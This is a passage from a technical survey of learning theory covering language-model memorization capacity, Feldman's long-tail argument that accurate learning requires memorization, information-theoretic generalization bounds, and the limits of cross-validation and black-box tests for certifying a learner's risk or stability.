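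On real text, the models stored individual passages until their capacity was full. Their loss on new text began to fall only with larger samples, from around 100,000 passages on, and unintended memorization declined as well. The loss on new text was highest when the information in the sample was about equal to the model's capacity, which is where double descent predicts a peak. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model that can no longer store passages one by one has to save space by using what the passages have in common.

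With enough data, the models completed training passages no more often than unseen ones, so what looked like recall was general knowledge of the language. Membership tests based on loss also weakened as the sample grew relative to the model's capacity. Morris and colleagues fitted a formula for this weakening to small models and checked it on two larger ones. For the larger of the two, with 1.5 billion parameters, the formula predicted test scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95 at three sample sizes, and the measured scores were 0.546, 0.711 and 0.959. For the smaller, it was less accurate in the middle of the range, predicting 0.75 when the measured score was 0.657.

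The formula implies that loss-based tests can do no better than guess about a typical text once there are 100 or more training tokens per parameter, as there are for current language models. Morris and colleagues mention one with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. If 3.6 bits per parameter holds at that size, the model can store about 0.002 bits per token on average. It could still store some passages in full, particularly any that occur many times in the data.

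Models do not always fill their storage capacity before they generalize. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small language-model networks on division modulo a prime number, where the model sees half of all possible problems and has to work out the rest. On such tasks a network sometimes fits its sample long before it gets new problems right, a delay known as *grokking*. By the random-label method, these networks could store about 0.785 bits per parameter. For the prime 113, the training answers contain about 43,000 bits, so a network with more than about 55,000 parameters can store them all.

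Some networks with more than enough capacity to store their sample still got new problems right as soon as they had fit it. Song and Ye compared how long networks of each size take to fit random answers with how long they take to learn the real rule. Increasing a network's size speeds up fitting random answers more than it speeds up learning the rule. The delay between fitting the sample and getting new problems right appeared consistently at roughly the size where storing becomes faster than learning. From measurements on primes up to 139, they predicted that for primes above about 168, no size of network would show the delay consistently. At 197 and 199, none of the sizes they tried showed it in all ten runs.

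## 2019 to 2025: whether accurate learning requires memorization

Image networks fit labels they could not have predicted, and language models can memorize passages of their training text. From 2019 on, several theorists argued that on some problems no learner can predict well without memorizing part of its sample, so better training methods could not always avoid memorization without losing accuracy.

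Their results concern two kinds of memorization. *Label memorization* means that a model gets an example's label right only because that example was in training. *Data memorization* means that a model holds information about particular training examples beyond what it holds about the distribution. For example, a model that stores a training papaya's colour to ten digits has memorized data, even if the other papayas in the sample already predict its taste.

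### Label memorization and the gap

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gave label memorization a formal definition. For example i in a sample:

memorization of i = P( label i is right after training on the whole sample ) − P( label i is right after training on the sample without i )

The probabilities are over the learner's random choices. On the island where half the papayas are tasty, the lookup table's memorization value is 1 for every tasty papaya, because it answers "yes" only to papayas it has stored. The value is 0 for the others, because the table answers "no" to them whether or not it has stored them. The average is 0.5, which is also the gap between the table's true risk and its training error.

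The two always agree in this way, for the same reason as in the replace-one identity: example i is fresh for a model trained without it. Averaged over all samples, this gives:

average memorization = expected true risk after n − 1 examples − expected training error after n examples

(The paper prints the two terms on the right in the opposite order.) The right-hand side differs from the expected gap only by one training example, so asking whether an accurate learner must memorize labels amounts to asking whether it must have a gap. By this measure, the small Inception network that Zhang and colleagues trained on CIFAR10 had an average memorization of about 0.14 with true labels and 0.90 with random ones.

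### The long tail

Feldman starts by observing that real data contain many groups of similar examples, a few of them common and most of them rare. Photographs of birds, for instance, show many species from different angles and in different surroundings. Suppose the island grows many varieties of papaya. All fruits of one variety taste the same, and knowing how one variety tastes doesn't help predict how another tastes.

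1. In a sample of n papayas, some varieties turn up exactly once. These papayas are *singletons*.
2. No other papaya in the sample predicts a singleton's taste, so a learner can reliably get it right only by memorizing its label.
3. If the singleton's variety makes up about 1/n of the market, remembering its taste makes the model right about that whole share. If the variety is so rare that the buyer will never meet it again, remembering it gains nothing.
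4. A single papaya gives no sign of how common its variety is. The learner can pick up the useful labels only by memorizing the useless ones too.

Feldman turns this into a lower bound:

expected true risk ≥ lowest expected risk of any learner + τ × expected number of singletons the model gets wrong

Here τ is the average market share of a variety, given that it turned up once in the sample. The averages run over many possible islands, because the learner is told how unequal the shares are but not which varieties have the large ones. The learner is compared with the best learner that also has only n papayas, not with the best rule, which would label every variety correctly.

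An example from the paper shows the size of the effect. Let 500 varieties each have 0.1% of the market and 500,000 varieties each have a millionth, so that each set makes up half of it. A sample of 1,000 papayas then contains about 184 singletons from the larger varieties and about 500 from the tiny ones. Here are two learners, both of which toss a coin for varieties they have never seen:

| Learner | Training error | True risk | Gap |
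|---|---|---|---|
| Memorizes the taste of every variety in the sample | 0% | 34.2% | 34.2 points |
| Tosses a coin for singletons too | 34.2% | 43.4% | 9.2 points |

The learner with the smaller gap has the higher true risk, so a bound on the gap favours the wrong learner. A fresh holdout would almost certainly rank the two correctly. Feldman criticizes bounds based on stability or Rademacher complexity for the same reason. Such a bound has to hold even if every singleton comes from a tiny variety, so anyone who used it to decide how many labels to memorize would memorize no singletons.

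About 500 of the labels that the better learner memorizes are almost useless. A buyer who knew which varieties were tiny could ignore them and add only about 0.025 points of error. Almost all the extra error from refusing to memorize comes from varieties with a share near 1/n. If ten varieties with 5% each replaced the 500 larger ones, about half the sample would still be singletons, but guessing their labels by coin toss would add only those 0.025 points.

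Feldman also gives figures for the *Zipf distribution*, a standard long-tailed distribution in which the share of the i-th most common variety is proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 varieties and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are singletons. If there are ten equally likely labels, a learner that guesses the singletons' labels has an error about 7 percentage points above the lowest attainable error of about 15%.

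The argument still largely holds when some labels are wrong. If one label in five is wrong at random, a singleton's label is still right 80% of the time, so it remains the best guess about its variety. Not fitting a singleton then adds 60% as much error as it would if all labels were correct, and the best learner memorizes singletons' labels, including the wrong ones. For a variety with many papayas in the sample, the majority label shows the true taste, so memorizing a wrong label would increase error.

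The argument needs one more assumption when no two papayas are alike. A model could then be wrong about only the papayas in its sample without any effect on its true risk, because none of them will come up again. Feldman therefore assumes that a learner's prediction for a training example tends to match its prediction for the rest of the group. Nearest neighbour has this property if each group is well separated from the others, and Feldman proves that some linear classifiers in many dimensions have it too. For neural networks it is a plausible conjecture. The lookup table lacks the property, so it gains nothing by memorizing.

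If the theory is right, any technique that limits memorization lowers accuracy, mostly on rare groups. Feldman cites results for differentially private training, which cannot memorize individual labels. Privately trained networks reached 98% accuracy on one set of digit images and 82.7% on a harder one. The same networks trained without privacy reached 99.2% and 92.8%.

### Tests on image data

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on real networks. Measuring memorization by its definition would mean retraining many times without each example, which is millions of runs for 50,000 examples. Instead, they trained thousands of networks on random 70% subsets of the data and, for each training example, compared the networks trained with it to those trained without it. They could reuse the same runs for every example, and also to measure how much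 each training example helps with each test example. They trained 4,000 networks each for MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-100 (small images in 100 classes), and 2,000 for ImageNet.

On ImageNet, about 32% of the training examples had a memorization value of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number of random examples lowered it by about 2.6. Feldman and Zhang inspected the memorized images and found a mixture of unusual but correctly labeled pictures, outliers and mislabeled ones, as the theory predicts.

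The theory also predicts that individual memorized examples improve accuracy on particular test examples. Feldman and Zhang searched for pairs of training and test examples from the same class in which the training example had a memorization value of at least 0.25 and including it in training raised the chance of a correct answer on the test example by at least 15 percentage points.

| Data set | Pairs found | Test examples in the pairs | Test examples that depend on only one training example |
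|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 (0.33% of the test set) | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 (8.88%) | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 (2.92%) | 1,298 |

They then retrained on CIFAR-100 without the training examples in these pairs. Test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. Nearly all of the loss, 2.38 of 2.54 points, came from the 888 test images in the pairs, on which accuracy dropped from 72% to 45%. The memorized examples therefore helped almost only on the few test images that resembled them.

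Part of this benefit comes from overlap between the training and test sets. When the influence exceeded 40 points, the training and test images were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from one series, particularly in CIFAR-100. Such test images are not fresh data. Over 80% of the pairs had a smaller influence, and most of those showed similar objects in unrelated photographs.

The experiments show that these networks gain accuracy from examples they memorize. They cannot show that every learner would have to memorize those examples, because that depends on group frequencies that nobody can observe directly. As a shortcut, Feldman and Zhang also tried keeping the representation of a network trained on all of CIFAR-100 and retraining only its last layer on subsets. With this method, 38 examples had memorization values above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole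 network, so most of the memorization was already in the representation.

*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test the theory on language tasks. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) concludes that evidence from images and text supports the theory, but finds it unclear how far the theoretical settings apply to typical data sets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorizing rare examples also helps a model handle combinations of them.

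### Problems that force a model to store whole examples

Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, asked when an accurate model must memorize a papaya's measurements, including those irrelevant to the task, as well as its taste, which takes only one bit. They measured this by how much an observer who already knows the distribution completely would learn about the sample from the model, so whatever the observer learns is specific to the sample.

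One of the two tasks is to name a papaya's variety from d yes-or-no attributes. Each variety has a small set of fixed attributes, which are the same in all its fruits, and the rest are decided by fair coin tosses. Suppose d is 10,000, each variety has about 500 fixed attributes, and the learner has stored one papaya from each of 1,000 varieties. A new papaya agrees with the stored one of its own variety on about 5,250 attributes. It agrees with each of the others on about 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50. Choosing the variety of the closest stored papaya is right about 95% of the time.

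Only 5% of what she stored matters, but one papaya per variety does not show which 5%. If she kept a random half of the attributes to save space, the right variety's lead would shrink from 5 standard deviations to 3.5. One of the 999 wrong varieties would then often do better by luck, and her accuracy would fall to about 61%. Brown and colleagues prove that better ways of saving space would not solve this problem. For suitable tasks with n examples, every learner whose error is within a small constant of the best must keep order n·d bits about its sample, a constant fraction of all the information in it. A person who already knew the varieties could write down an accurate model that is exponentially smaller in d.

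Brown and colleagues' other task imitates language modeling. Each group has a hidden string of d bits. A training example shows the beginning of the string, cut off at a random point, and its label is the next bit. A test example can cut the string off anywhere, so the learner needs all of the beginning it has seen. Without noise, a learner within 1 percentage point of the lowest possible error must keep at least 86% of that beginning on average. When some bits are wrong at random, the learner cannot tell which, so it has to store the errors too. They prove that in this task a nearly optimal learner's model contains nearly all the information in a large subset of the examples.

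The standard information bound on the gap, √(I(S;W)/(2n)), is useless for every accurate learner on these tasks, since I(S;W) is of order n·d. The theorems do not by themselves give a way to extract training data from a model, but Brown and colleagues also trained classifiers on artificial data of the first kind and, by querying them, recovered over 97% of the bits of the singletons on average.

This argument depends on the sample being small relative to the number of varieties. If there are as many equally common varieties as papayas in the sample, about 37% of the papayas are singletons. Once the sample is larger than the number of varieties by a logarithmic factor, there are almost no singletons, and the lower bound falls to nearly zero.

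### How the requirement falls as examples accumulate

The theorem of Brown and colleagues counts only groups with a single example. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu, 2025) analyzes groups with several. Its learner sees n papayas of one variety and must decide whether a new papaya belongs to that variety. The paper defines *excess data memorization* as the information the model contains about the sample minus the information it contains about the variety.

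Suppose that each papaya has d normally distributed measurements and that two papayas of the same variety are only faintly alike, with a correlation of about 1/√d in each measurement. Over all d measurements together, that is just enough to recognize the variety from one example. The proof then has three steps:

1. If two normal quantities have correlation c, at most a fraction c² of the information that a model extracts from one of them is information about the other. This is a *strong data processing inequality*. Here c² is about 1/d.
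2. To be right about new papayas at least two thirds of the time, a model must hold some constant amount of information about them. It gets that information only from its training papaya, so it must hold order d bits about that papaya.
3. Little of this is information about the variety itself, because each measurement of a papaya says little about its variety. Most of the d bits are therefore excess.

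With n training papayas, the fraction in step 1 rises to about n/d, and the required excess memorization falls to order d/n. Ignoring constants, for d = 10,000 this is 10,000 bits with one example, 1,000 with ten and 100 with a hundred. Simple learners achieve this d/n rate up to logarithmic factors when n is at most √d. In a version with yes-or-no attributes, almost no memorization is necessary once n exceeds about √d·log d.

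How fast the requirement falls with more examples depends strongly on the problem. For varieties with a few fixed attributes, the task from the 2020 paper, Feldman and colleagues find that the requirement is of order d/4^n, so each further example divides it by four. With a second or third papaya, the learner can tell which attributes are irrelevant, because those rarely take the same value in every example.

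Real data contain many such groups of different sizes, and Feldman and colleagues extend the bound to mixtures, where the groups with the fewest examples contribute the most to it. They suggest that language models face the same problem. Contexts with similar meanings lie close together in a model's internal representation, and many of these clusters have few examples in the training data. It is not known how well normal distributions describe the clusters, so the theorem gives a reason to expect language models to store some text verbatim but does not predict how much.

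### Stochastic convex optimization

Other theorists studied the same question in a setting with no labels and no rare groups. In *stochastic convex optimization*, the learner chooses a point θ from a convex set, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Each example assigns every θ a loss that is convex, or bowl-shaped, in θ. After seeing n independent examples, the learner must return a θ whose true risk is within e of the lowest in the set, where e is the target excess risk.

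The usual conditions are that θ lies within distance 1 of the origin and that the loss never changes by more than the distance θ moves. Under these conditions, order 1/e² examples are necessary and sufficient, however many dimensions θ has. Regularized learners and suitable forms of gradient descent need only this many, but some minimizers of training error need a sample that grows with the dimension. This makes the setting a popular simplified model of large networks.

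Livni (2023), in *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds*, proved that the mutual information between sample and model has to grow with the dimension in this setting. Since the sample size does not, the mutual information bound cannot explain why these learners work. The result leaves open how many examples a model memorizes, because storing a single example in full would also make the mutual information grow with the dimension.

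Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024) settled this question in *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization* using conditional mutual information (CMI). CMI measures how well an observer can use a model to tell training examples from unused ones, and it is at most one bit per example. In their main construction, an example is a list of d readings, each either 1/√d or −1/√d. The *score* of θ on an example is the sum of each reading times the matching coordinate of θ, and the loss is minus the score. The best θ points in the direction of the average example.

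A learner adds up 400 examples, each a list of a million coin tosses, and scales the sum to a vector θ of length 1. In so many dimensions the examples are nearly at right angles to each other, so θ scores about 1/√400 = 0.05 on each of them. On a fresh example its score averages zero, with a standard deviation of 0.001. An observer could therefore identify all 400 training examples without a mistake, so CMI is 400 bits, or 277 nats. The actual gap is 0.05, but the CMI bound for this setting is √(8·CMI/n) = 2.35, which is uninformative because the loss lies between −1 and 1 and no gap can exceed 2.

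For coin tosses, a learner could avoid the leak by always returning zero. The theorem of Attias and colleagues is that no learner can avoid it on every distribution. For learners that stay within the unit ball, the proof goes roughly like this:

1. Choose a distribution whose average example has a length of order e and a direction that the learner cannot know beforehand. For its excess risk to be below e, θ has to point largely in that direction.
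2. The learner finds out about the direction only from its examples, so θ must line up with the examples themselves. A *fingerprinting* lemma, a relative of the tool behind Steinke and Ullman's lower bound for adaptive questions, makes this precise. With suitable weights, the scores of θ on the training examples, measured relative to the average example, have to add up to order 1/e.
3. Because the examples are nearly at right angles, a θ of length 1 can collect a total score of at most about √m from any m of them. Reaching 1/e takes order 1/e² examples.
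4. On those examples θ scores higher than it would on fresh ones, which gives them away.

For every learner with excess risk e, there is a distribution on which its CMI is at least of order 1/e², if d is at least of order n²·log n. A learner that uses the fewest possible examples has n of order 1/e², so its CMI is a constant fraction of n, and the CMI bound on its generalization gap stays constant while its excess risk goes to zero. Measuring the information about each example separately does not help. Compression bounds also fail, because any compression scheme that learns this problem at the optimal rate must keep a constant fraction of the sample.

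A learner with more data than it needs can pick order 1/e² of its examples at random and ignore the others, which then have no effect on the model. Attias and colleagues use this to prove that the lower bound is tight. If the loss curves upward by at least a fixed amount everywhere, order 1/e examples are enough to learn, and the required CMI also falls to order 1/e.

They also construct an observer that identifies individual training examples. Its chance of mistaking even one fresh example for a training example can be made arbitrarily small, and with constant probability it still recognizes order 1/e² of the training examples. The observer needs to know the distribution.

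### Where privacy ends and tracing begins

A differentially private learner cannot expose its examples in this way, but privacy limits its accuracy. In *On the Dichotomy Between Privacy and Traceability in ℓp Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2025), Voitovych, Haghifam and colleagues asked whether every learner with a lower excess risk than privacy allows must expose its examples, and how many. They call a learner *traceable* for m examples if some test recognizes m of its training examples on average and flags a fresh example with only a small fixed probability.

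With ordinary distance, the lowest excess risk of a private learner is of order 1/√n + √d/n, for a fixed privacy level and ignoring logarithms. Without privacy it is of order 1/√n, so privacy raises the risk substantially once d is well above n. Voitovych and colleagues show a nearly sharp threshold at the private level of risk. A learner can reach that level without exposing any example, but on some problem every learner that beats it by a logarithmic factor exposes order 1/e² examples, where e is its excess risk. If the learner uses the smallest possible sample, that is a constant fraction of the sample. The same holds for the ℓp norms with p between 1 and 2 (p = 2 is ordinary distance, and p = 1 adds up the absolute differences). For p above 2, the best private risk is unknown, but a similar threshold exists.

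In ordinary classification, by contrast, a learner can be accurate while exposing few of its examples. Voitovych and colleagues prove that if the collection of rules has a finite VC dimension D, some learners expose at most order D·log² n of their n training examples, a share that shrinks toward zero as n grows. The result covers thresholds on an unlimited range of readings, which no private learner can learn. So even when a problem cannot be learned privately, an accurate learner does not always have to expose much of its sample. The bound does not limit exposure in Feldman's long-tail problems, because their collections of rules can label more varieties than there are examples.

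### A substitute that nobody can trace

Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi (2025), in *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization*, gave two replies to Attias and colleagues. The first is a new bound. They project the model at random onto very few dimensions, add noise, and map the result back to the original space. The original model's gap is then at most a CMI term for this substitute plus the difference between the two models' gaps, which they can bound separately. Negrea and colleagues had used a substitute model in a similar way to defend uniform convergence. On the hard problem above, the new bound is 8/√n for every learner and every distribution. With 400 examples that is 0.4, which is eight times the actual gap in the coin-toss example, but the bound is no longer empty and it shrinks at the right rate.

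Their second answer concerns memorization itself. They prove that every learner for this problem has a substitute whose average gap is almost the same and whose training examples no observer can trace. More exactly, an observer who recognizes a constant fraction of the sample with some probability must also accuse fresh examples at least that often. Sefidgaran and colleagues conclude that memorization is not necessary for good generalization. The two theorems are compatible, because they make different claims:

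| | Attias and colleagues | Sefidgaran and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Which learners | Every learner with excess risk e | Every learner, accurate or not |
| What exists | A distribution and an observer, both of which may depend on the learner | A substitute for the learner |
| On which data | That one distribution | Every distribution |
| Conclusion | The observer recognizes order 1/e² training examples | No observer can trace a constant fraction of the sample |
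| Accuracy of the model that the conclusion is about | Excess risk of at most e | Nearly the same gap as the original, with no guarantee for excess risk |

A learner that always returns the same model has a small generalization gap and memorizes nothing. Contradicting Attias and colleagues would take an accurate learner that meets their conditions and whose training examples nobody can trace. The theorem on substitutes does not provide one. Its authors acknowledge that the lower bound does not apply to their substitute, because it does not stay within the unit ball.

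According to Sefidgaran and colleagues, the substitute equals the original model on average over the random projection and noise. Since the loss in this problem is proportional to θ, the substitute's average true risk should also match the original's, so its excess risk stays low on average. But the substitute is much longer than the original, because a random projection from d dimensions to k and back stretches a vector by a factor of about √(d/k). Their theorem uses k = 500·ln n in its simplest case, and the lower bound needs d of order n²·ln n. The factor is then about n/22, or roughly 45,000 for a million examples.

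Shrinking the substitute to fit inside the ball shrinks its score on the average example by the same factor, so its true risk is hardly better than that of the model that always returns zero. Leaving the ball does not help a learner in general either, because Attias and colleagues also prove their lower bound on CMI for unrestricted learners, though with a more delicate argument than the one for learners that stay inside.

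## 1998 to 2024: certifying one model and certifying the learner that made it

The theorems on memorization are about learners, as are most published claims that one training method beats another. A holdout certifies only the model scored on it. Scoring that model on more fresh data gives no information about the models the learner would have returned from other training samples.

The *learner's risk* is the average true risk of the models it produces from samples of a given size n. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for applied researchers, advises stating which risk a reported validation result estimates.

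### A learner that fails on one sample in ten

Suppose a learner trains on 1,000 papayas, on an island where half of all papayas are tasty. On nine samples in ten it returns a model with a true risk of 5%, and on the rest it returns the model that answers "no" to everything, which has a true risk of 50%. The learner's risk, averaged over samples, is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 50% = 9.5%, which is not the risk of any model it returns.

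The buyer trains once and scores the model on fresh papayas. Nine times in ten, she gets an error of about 5%. With a million fresh papayas, she would know that model's risk to within 0.14 percentage points but still have no evidence of the bad case. To have a 95% chance of seeing the bad case at least once, she must train on 29 independent samples of 1,000 papayas, because 0.9^29 is just under 5%. That takes 29,000 training papayas, plus a few fresh ones to test each model.

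Splitting one sample in many ways is no substitute for drawing many independent samples. Suppose the learner produces a bad model whenever its training sample contains a certain rare fruit, which makes up about one in 9,500 papayas on the market. About 10% of samples of 1,000 papayas then contain one. *K-fold cross-validation* divides a sample into K equal parts, called folds, and trains K models, each on all but one fold. It tests each model on the fold left out and averages the results. With ten folds and no rare fruit in the sample, all ten models are good and the estimate is near 5%. With one rare fruit, nine of the ten models are bad, with error near 50%, and the estimate is about 45.5%.

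Averaged over all samples, the estimate is 9.1%, which is exactly the learner's risk when it trains on 900 papayas. The average cross-validation estimate generally equals the learner's risk at the size of the training sets used, as Arlot and Celisse stated in 2010 and *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) restates. In this example, though, the estimate from any one sample is never close to 9%.

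### What cross-validation estimates

In 1998 Dietterich distinguished judging a model from judging a learner. As Luo and Barber recount, he pointed out that drawing conclusions about a learner requires assuming that its performance changes smoothly with training sample size. In 2003 Nadeau and Bengio showed that ignoring the randomness of the training sample can badly undermine such conclusions. They proposed a correction for repeated random splits, based on the correlation between the results of different splits.

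The correlation arises because each example helps to train the models that score the others. In 2004 Bengio and Grandvalet showed that the variance of a K-fold estimate depends on three numbers:

variance = (1/n)·a + ((n/K − 1)/n)·b + ((n − n/K)/n)·c

Here a is the variance of the loss on one example, b is the covariance of the losses on two examples in the same fold, and c is the covariance for two examples in different folds. The usual margin-of-error formula keeps only the term in a, so the margin is too small when b and c are positive, as they typically are.

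They also proved that no unbiased estimate of this variance can be computed from a single run of cross-validation. Let μ be the expected loss. The expected value of a squared loss is a + μ², that of a product of two losses from the same fold is b + μ², and that of a product across folds is c + μ². The three weights in the formula add up to 1, so combining a run's averages of these quantities with the same weights gives, in expectation, the variance plus μ². Subtracting μ² would require a separate estimate of it, but a run gives only three averages for the four unknowns a, b, c and μ.

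The error can be large in practice. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, simulated a yes-or-no problem with 90 examples and 1,000 features, only four of which mattered. The usual 90% intervals missed the true risk 31% of the time, and would have had to be about 1.6 times wider to miss it only 10% of the time. The paper proposes *nested cross-validation*, which measures how much the estimate varies across many subsamples. Its intervals had approximately correct coverage in many examples where the usual ones failed.

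They also asked whether cross-validation estimates the risk of the model at hand or the learner's risk. For *least squares*, which fits a weighted sum of the inputs by minimizing squared error, they proved that it is better at estimating the learner's risk. Their proof assumes normally distributed noise of constant size:

1. The true risk of the fitted model depends on the data only through its fitted weights.
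2. The cross-validation estimate depends only on the *residuals*, the differences between the observed labels and the fitted values.
3. For given inputs, the fitted weights and the residuals are independent, by a classical result. The estimate is therefore independent of the model's true risk.

Suppose two buyers record identical measurements of 1,000 papayas, but their sweetness scores contain different random errors. The second buyer's cross-validation estimate is as accurate for the first buyer's model as the first buyer's own estimate. Bates and colleagues show that the same holds for other common methods, including splitting the data and then refitting on all of it. The difference between one model's risk and the learner's average risk matters when the number of features is a sizeable fraction of the number of examples. With few features and many examples, the two risks are so close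 that one estimate can be used for both.

A third possible target is the average risk of the K models trained during cross-validation. The K-fold bounds in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) apply to this average, not to the final model trained on the complete sample. According to O'Connell and Speiser's *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (2026), Bayle and colleagues' 2020 confidence interval is also for this average, while a 2020 theorem by Austern and Zhou concerns the learner's risk.

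Cross-validation can still estimate the final model's risk, but less precisely than a fresh holdout of n examples would. Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger (2025), in *The Structure of Cross-Validation Error*, studied the mean squared difference between the K-fold estimate and that risk. For a rule fixed in advance, this error is at most 1/(4n). For every learner that minimizes training error, some distribution makes it at least of order √K/n. For some learners it is of order K/n, so ten-fold cross-validation on 1,000 examples is no more accurate, up to a constant factor, than a single holdout of 100.

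More folds can make cross-validation less accurate, for example when labels are coin tosses and the learner predicts whichever taste is more common in its sample. About one in forty baskets of 1,000 papayas is evenly split, and on these the learner's leave-one-out error is 100%. These baskets alone contribute 0.0063 to the estimate's average squared error, 25 times the figure for a fixed rule. Nachum and colleagues prove that with three folds the average squared error is of order 1/n. For other learners, the estimate is most accurate with as many folds as possible, so no number of folds is best for all learners.

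O'Connell and Speiser find that, under some conditions on the learner, leave-one-out has the smallest variance of any K-fold scheme. They assume that joint effects of several examples contribute little to the variance, which is false for the majority learner on coin-toss labels.

### Tests that can only run the learner

Cross-validation is one of many procedures that judge a learner by running it. Luo and Barber asked how well any such procedure could possibly do. A *black-box test* receives N examples and a learner whose code it cannot examine, and proceeds as follows:

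1. Build any data set, by splitting or resampling the N examples or by inventing new ones.
2. Train the learner on that data set and inspect the resulting model in full.
3. Use everything learned so far to design the next data set, and repeat any finite number of times.
4. Return a verdict, "certified" or "not certified".

The aim is to certify that the learner's risk at training size n is below a threshold τ. For every learner and every distribution where the risk is τ or more, the test may certify the learner with probability at most α. The test's *power* is the probability that it certifies a learner whose risk is below τ.

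Let R be the learner's risk and M the highest risk that any rule could have on the distribution. For bounded losses and infinitely many possible examples, Luo and Barber prove that

power ≤ α · ( (M − R) / (M − τ) )^(N/n)

apart from a small correction to τ that vanishes as N grows. The idea behind the bound is the rare fruit of the earlier example, now placed where no test will find it:

1. A test trains only finitely often, so some possible papaya has practically no chance of appearing in any data set it builds. Call this papaya the trigger.
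2. Change the learner so that it returns the worst possible model whenever the trigger is in its sample, and otherwise behaves as before. Give the trigger a tiny share of the market, chosen so that a sample of n papayas misses it with probability (M − τ)/(M − R). The changed learner's risk is then exactly τ, so a valid test certifies it with probability at most α.
3. All N of the test's own papayas miss the trigger with probability ((M − τ)/(M − R))^(N/n). When they do, the test sees just what it would have seen with the original learner, and is just as likely to certify it.
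4. The power on the original learner, multiplied by the probability in step 3, is therefore at most α. Dividing gives the bound.

Suppose that a papaya's reading determines its taste, so that M is 1, and that the buyer wants to certify that a learner beats guessing, with τ = 50% and α = 5%. She has one more papaya than the learner needs for training. Even if the learner returns a perfect model every time, no black-box test can certify the learner with a probability above about 10%. Five fresh papayas are enough to certify a single model, because a perfect model always gets all five right and a model with a true risk of 50% does so only 3% of the time.

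The table gives the highest possible power for three learners, with α = 5% and M = 1.

| Available data N, as a multiple of the training size n | Learner's risk 0%, certify below 50% | Learner's risk 9.5%, certify below 20% | Learner's risk 5%, certify below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5.7% | 5.3% |
| 4 | 80% | 8.2% | 6.2% |
| 10 | no limit from the theorem | 17% | 8.6% |
| 30 | no limit from the theorem | no limit from the theorem | 25% |

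If the loss has no upper limit, as with squared error, the trigger can be arbitrarily rare because its effect on the loss can be arbitrarily large. The test's power is therefore at most α, however much data there is. At α = 5%, the test is no better than one that ignores the data and certifies 5% of learners at random.

A simple test nearly reaches the bound when losses are 0 or 1. It divides the N examples into batches of n + 1, trains on n examples from each batch, and scores the model on the one left over. Each model errs independently with probability equal to the learner's risk, so the test only has to count the errors. With a single batch and τ = 50%, a learner no better than guessing gets the one test papaya right half the time. The test can therefore certify only one in ten of the learners that get it right, chosen at random, so even a perfect learner passes only 10% of the time.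 Cross-validation, resampling and simulated data use the examples more thoroughly, but the theorem implies that they can do almost no better.

Comparing two learners is no easier, because a pair of learners can be treated as one learner that returns two predictions. When N equals n, the probability of correctly certifying that one learner is better than another is at most about 2α, whatever the size of the difference. Luo and Barber note that older results showing that cross-validation can identify the better of two learners generally hold only in the limit of large samples and under restrictive conditions on the data. *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation* (2025) reports a failure of a common procedure for measuring confidence in differences between learners, and warns against drawing strong conclusions from small differences.

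### Why assuming stability rarely helps

Nobody builds a learner with a secret trigger, so it seems fair to rule such learners out. Stability looks like the right assumption because it limits the influence of one training example. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) describes stability as a natural condition that reasonable procedures often satisfy, and reviews the theorems that use it to derive confidence intervals for cross-validation.

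Luo and Barber measure stability by the average change in loss on a new example when one training example is removed. For losses between 0 and 1, they prove that the limit on a test's power is the same whether we assume this change is at most 2/n or assume nothing. The average change can be small even when the learner sometimes fails badly. In the example of the learner that fails on one sample in ten, removing a papaya matters only if it was the sample's one rare fruit, and the chance of that is about one in 10,500. The average change in loss is then about 0.005 percentage points, far below the 0.2 points that 2/n allows for 1,000 papayas. Yet the learner's models have risks of either 5% or 50%.

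Much stronger stability does help. Luo and Barber show that, on average over samples, a model's true risk differs from the learner's risk by at most 2n times the average change in loss. For the learner in the example, this bound is about 9.5 points, and the actual difference is 8.1. If the average change shrinks faster than 1/n, all the learner's models come to have nearly the same risk as n grows, so a holdout estimate for one also estimates the learner's risk. Stability makes the learner's risk testable only when its models' risks barely differ.

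Luo and Barber leave open whether some other mild assumption about the learner or the data would be enough.

### Testing stability itself

A user who wants to rely on stability has to know that the learner has it. For neural networks and other complex learners, a proof is often out of reach. Kim and Barber (2021), in *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability*, asked whether experiments could fill the gap. They call a learner stable if removing one training example changes the prediction for a new input by more than ε with probability at most δ. Let δ\* be the actual probability of such a change. With enough unlabeled inputs, the power of any valid black-box test satisfies

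power ≤ α · ( (1 − δ\*) / (1 − δ) )^(N/n)

If all the labeled data go into one training sample, N equals n. With α and δ both at 10%, a learner whose predictions never change then passes at most 11% of the time. The best test in this case trains the learner only twice, once with a particular example and once without it, and more runs don't improve the test. A test needs about 22 samples of size n to certify this learner every time.

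Restricting the learner to simple models, even constants or straight lines, hardly helps because the difficulty lies in how the learner chooses among them. Kim and Barber do not regard the result as hopeless for someone studying a learner at a sample size far smaller than the available data, but it is discouraging for someone who needs to assume stability at the full sample size.

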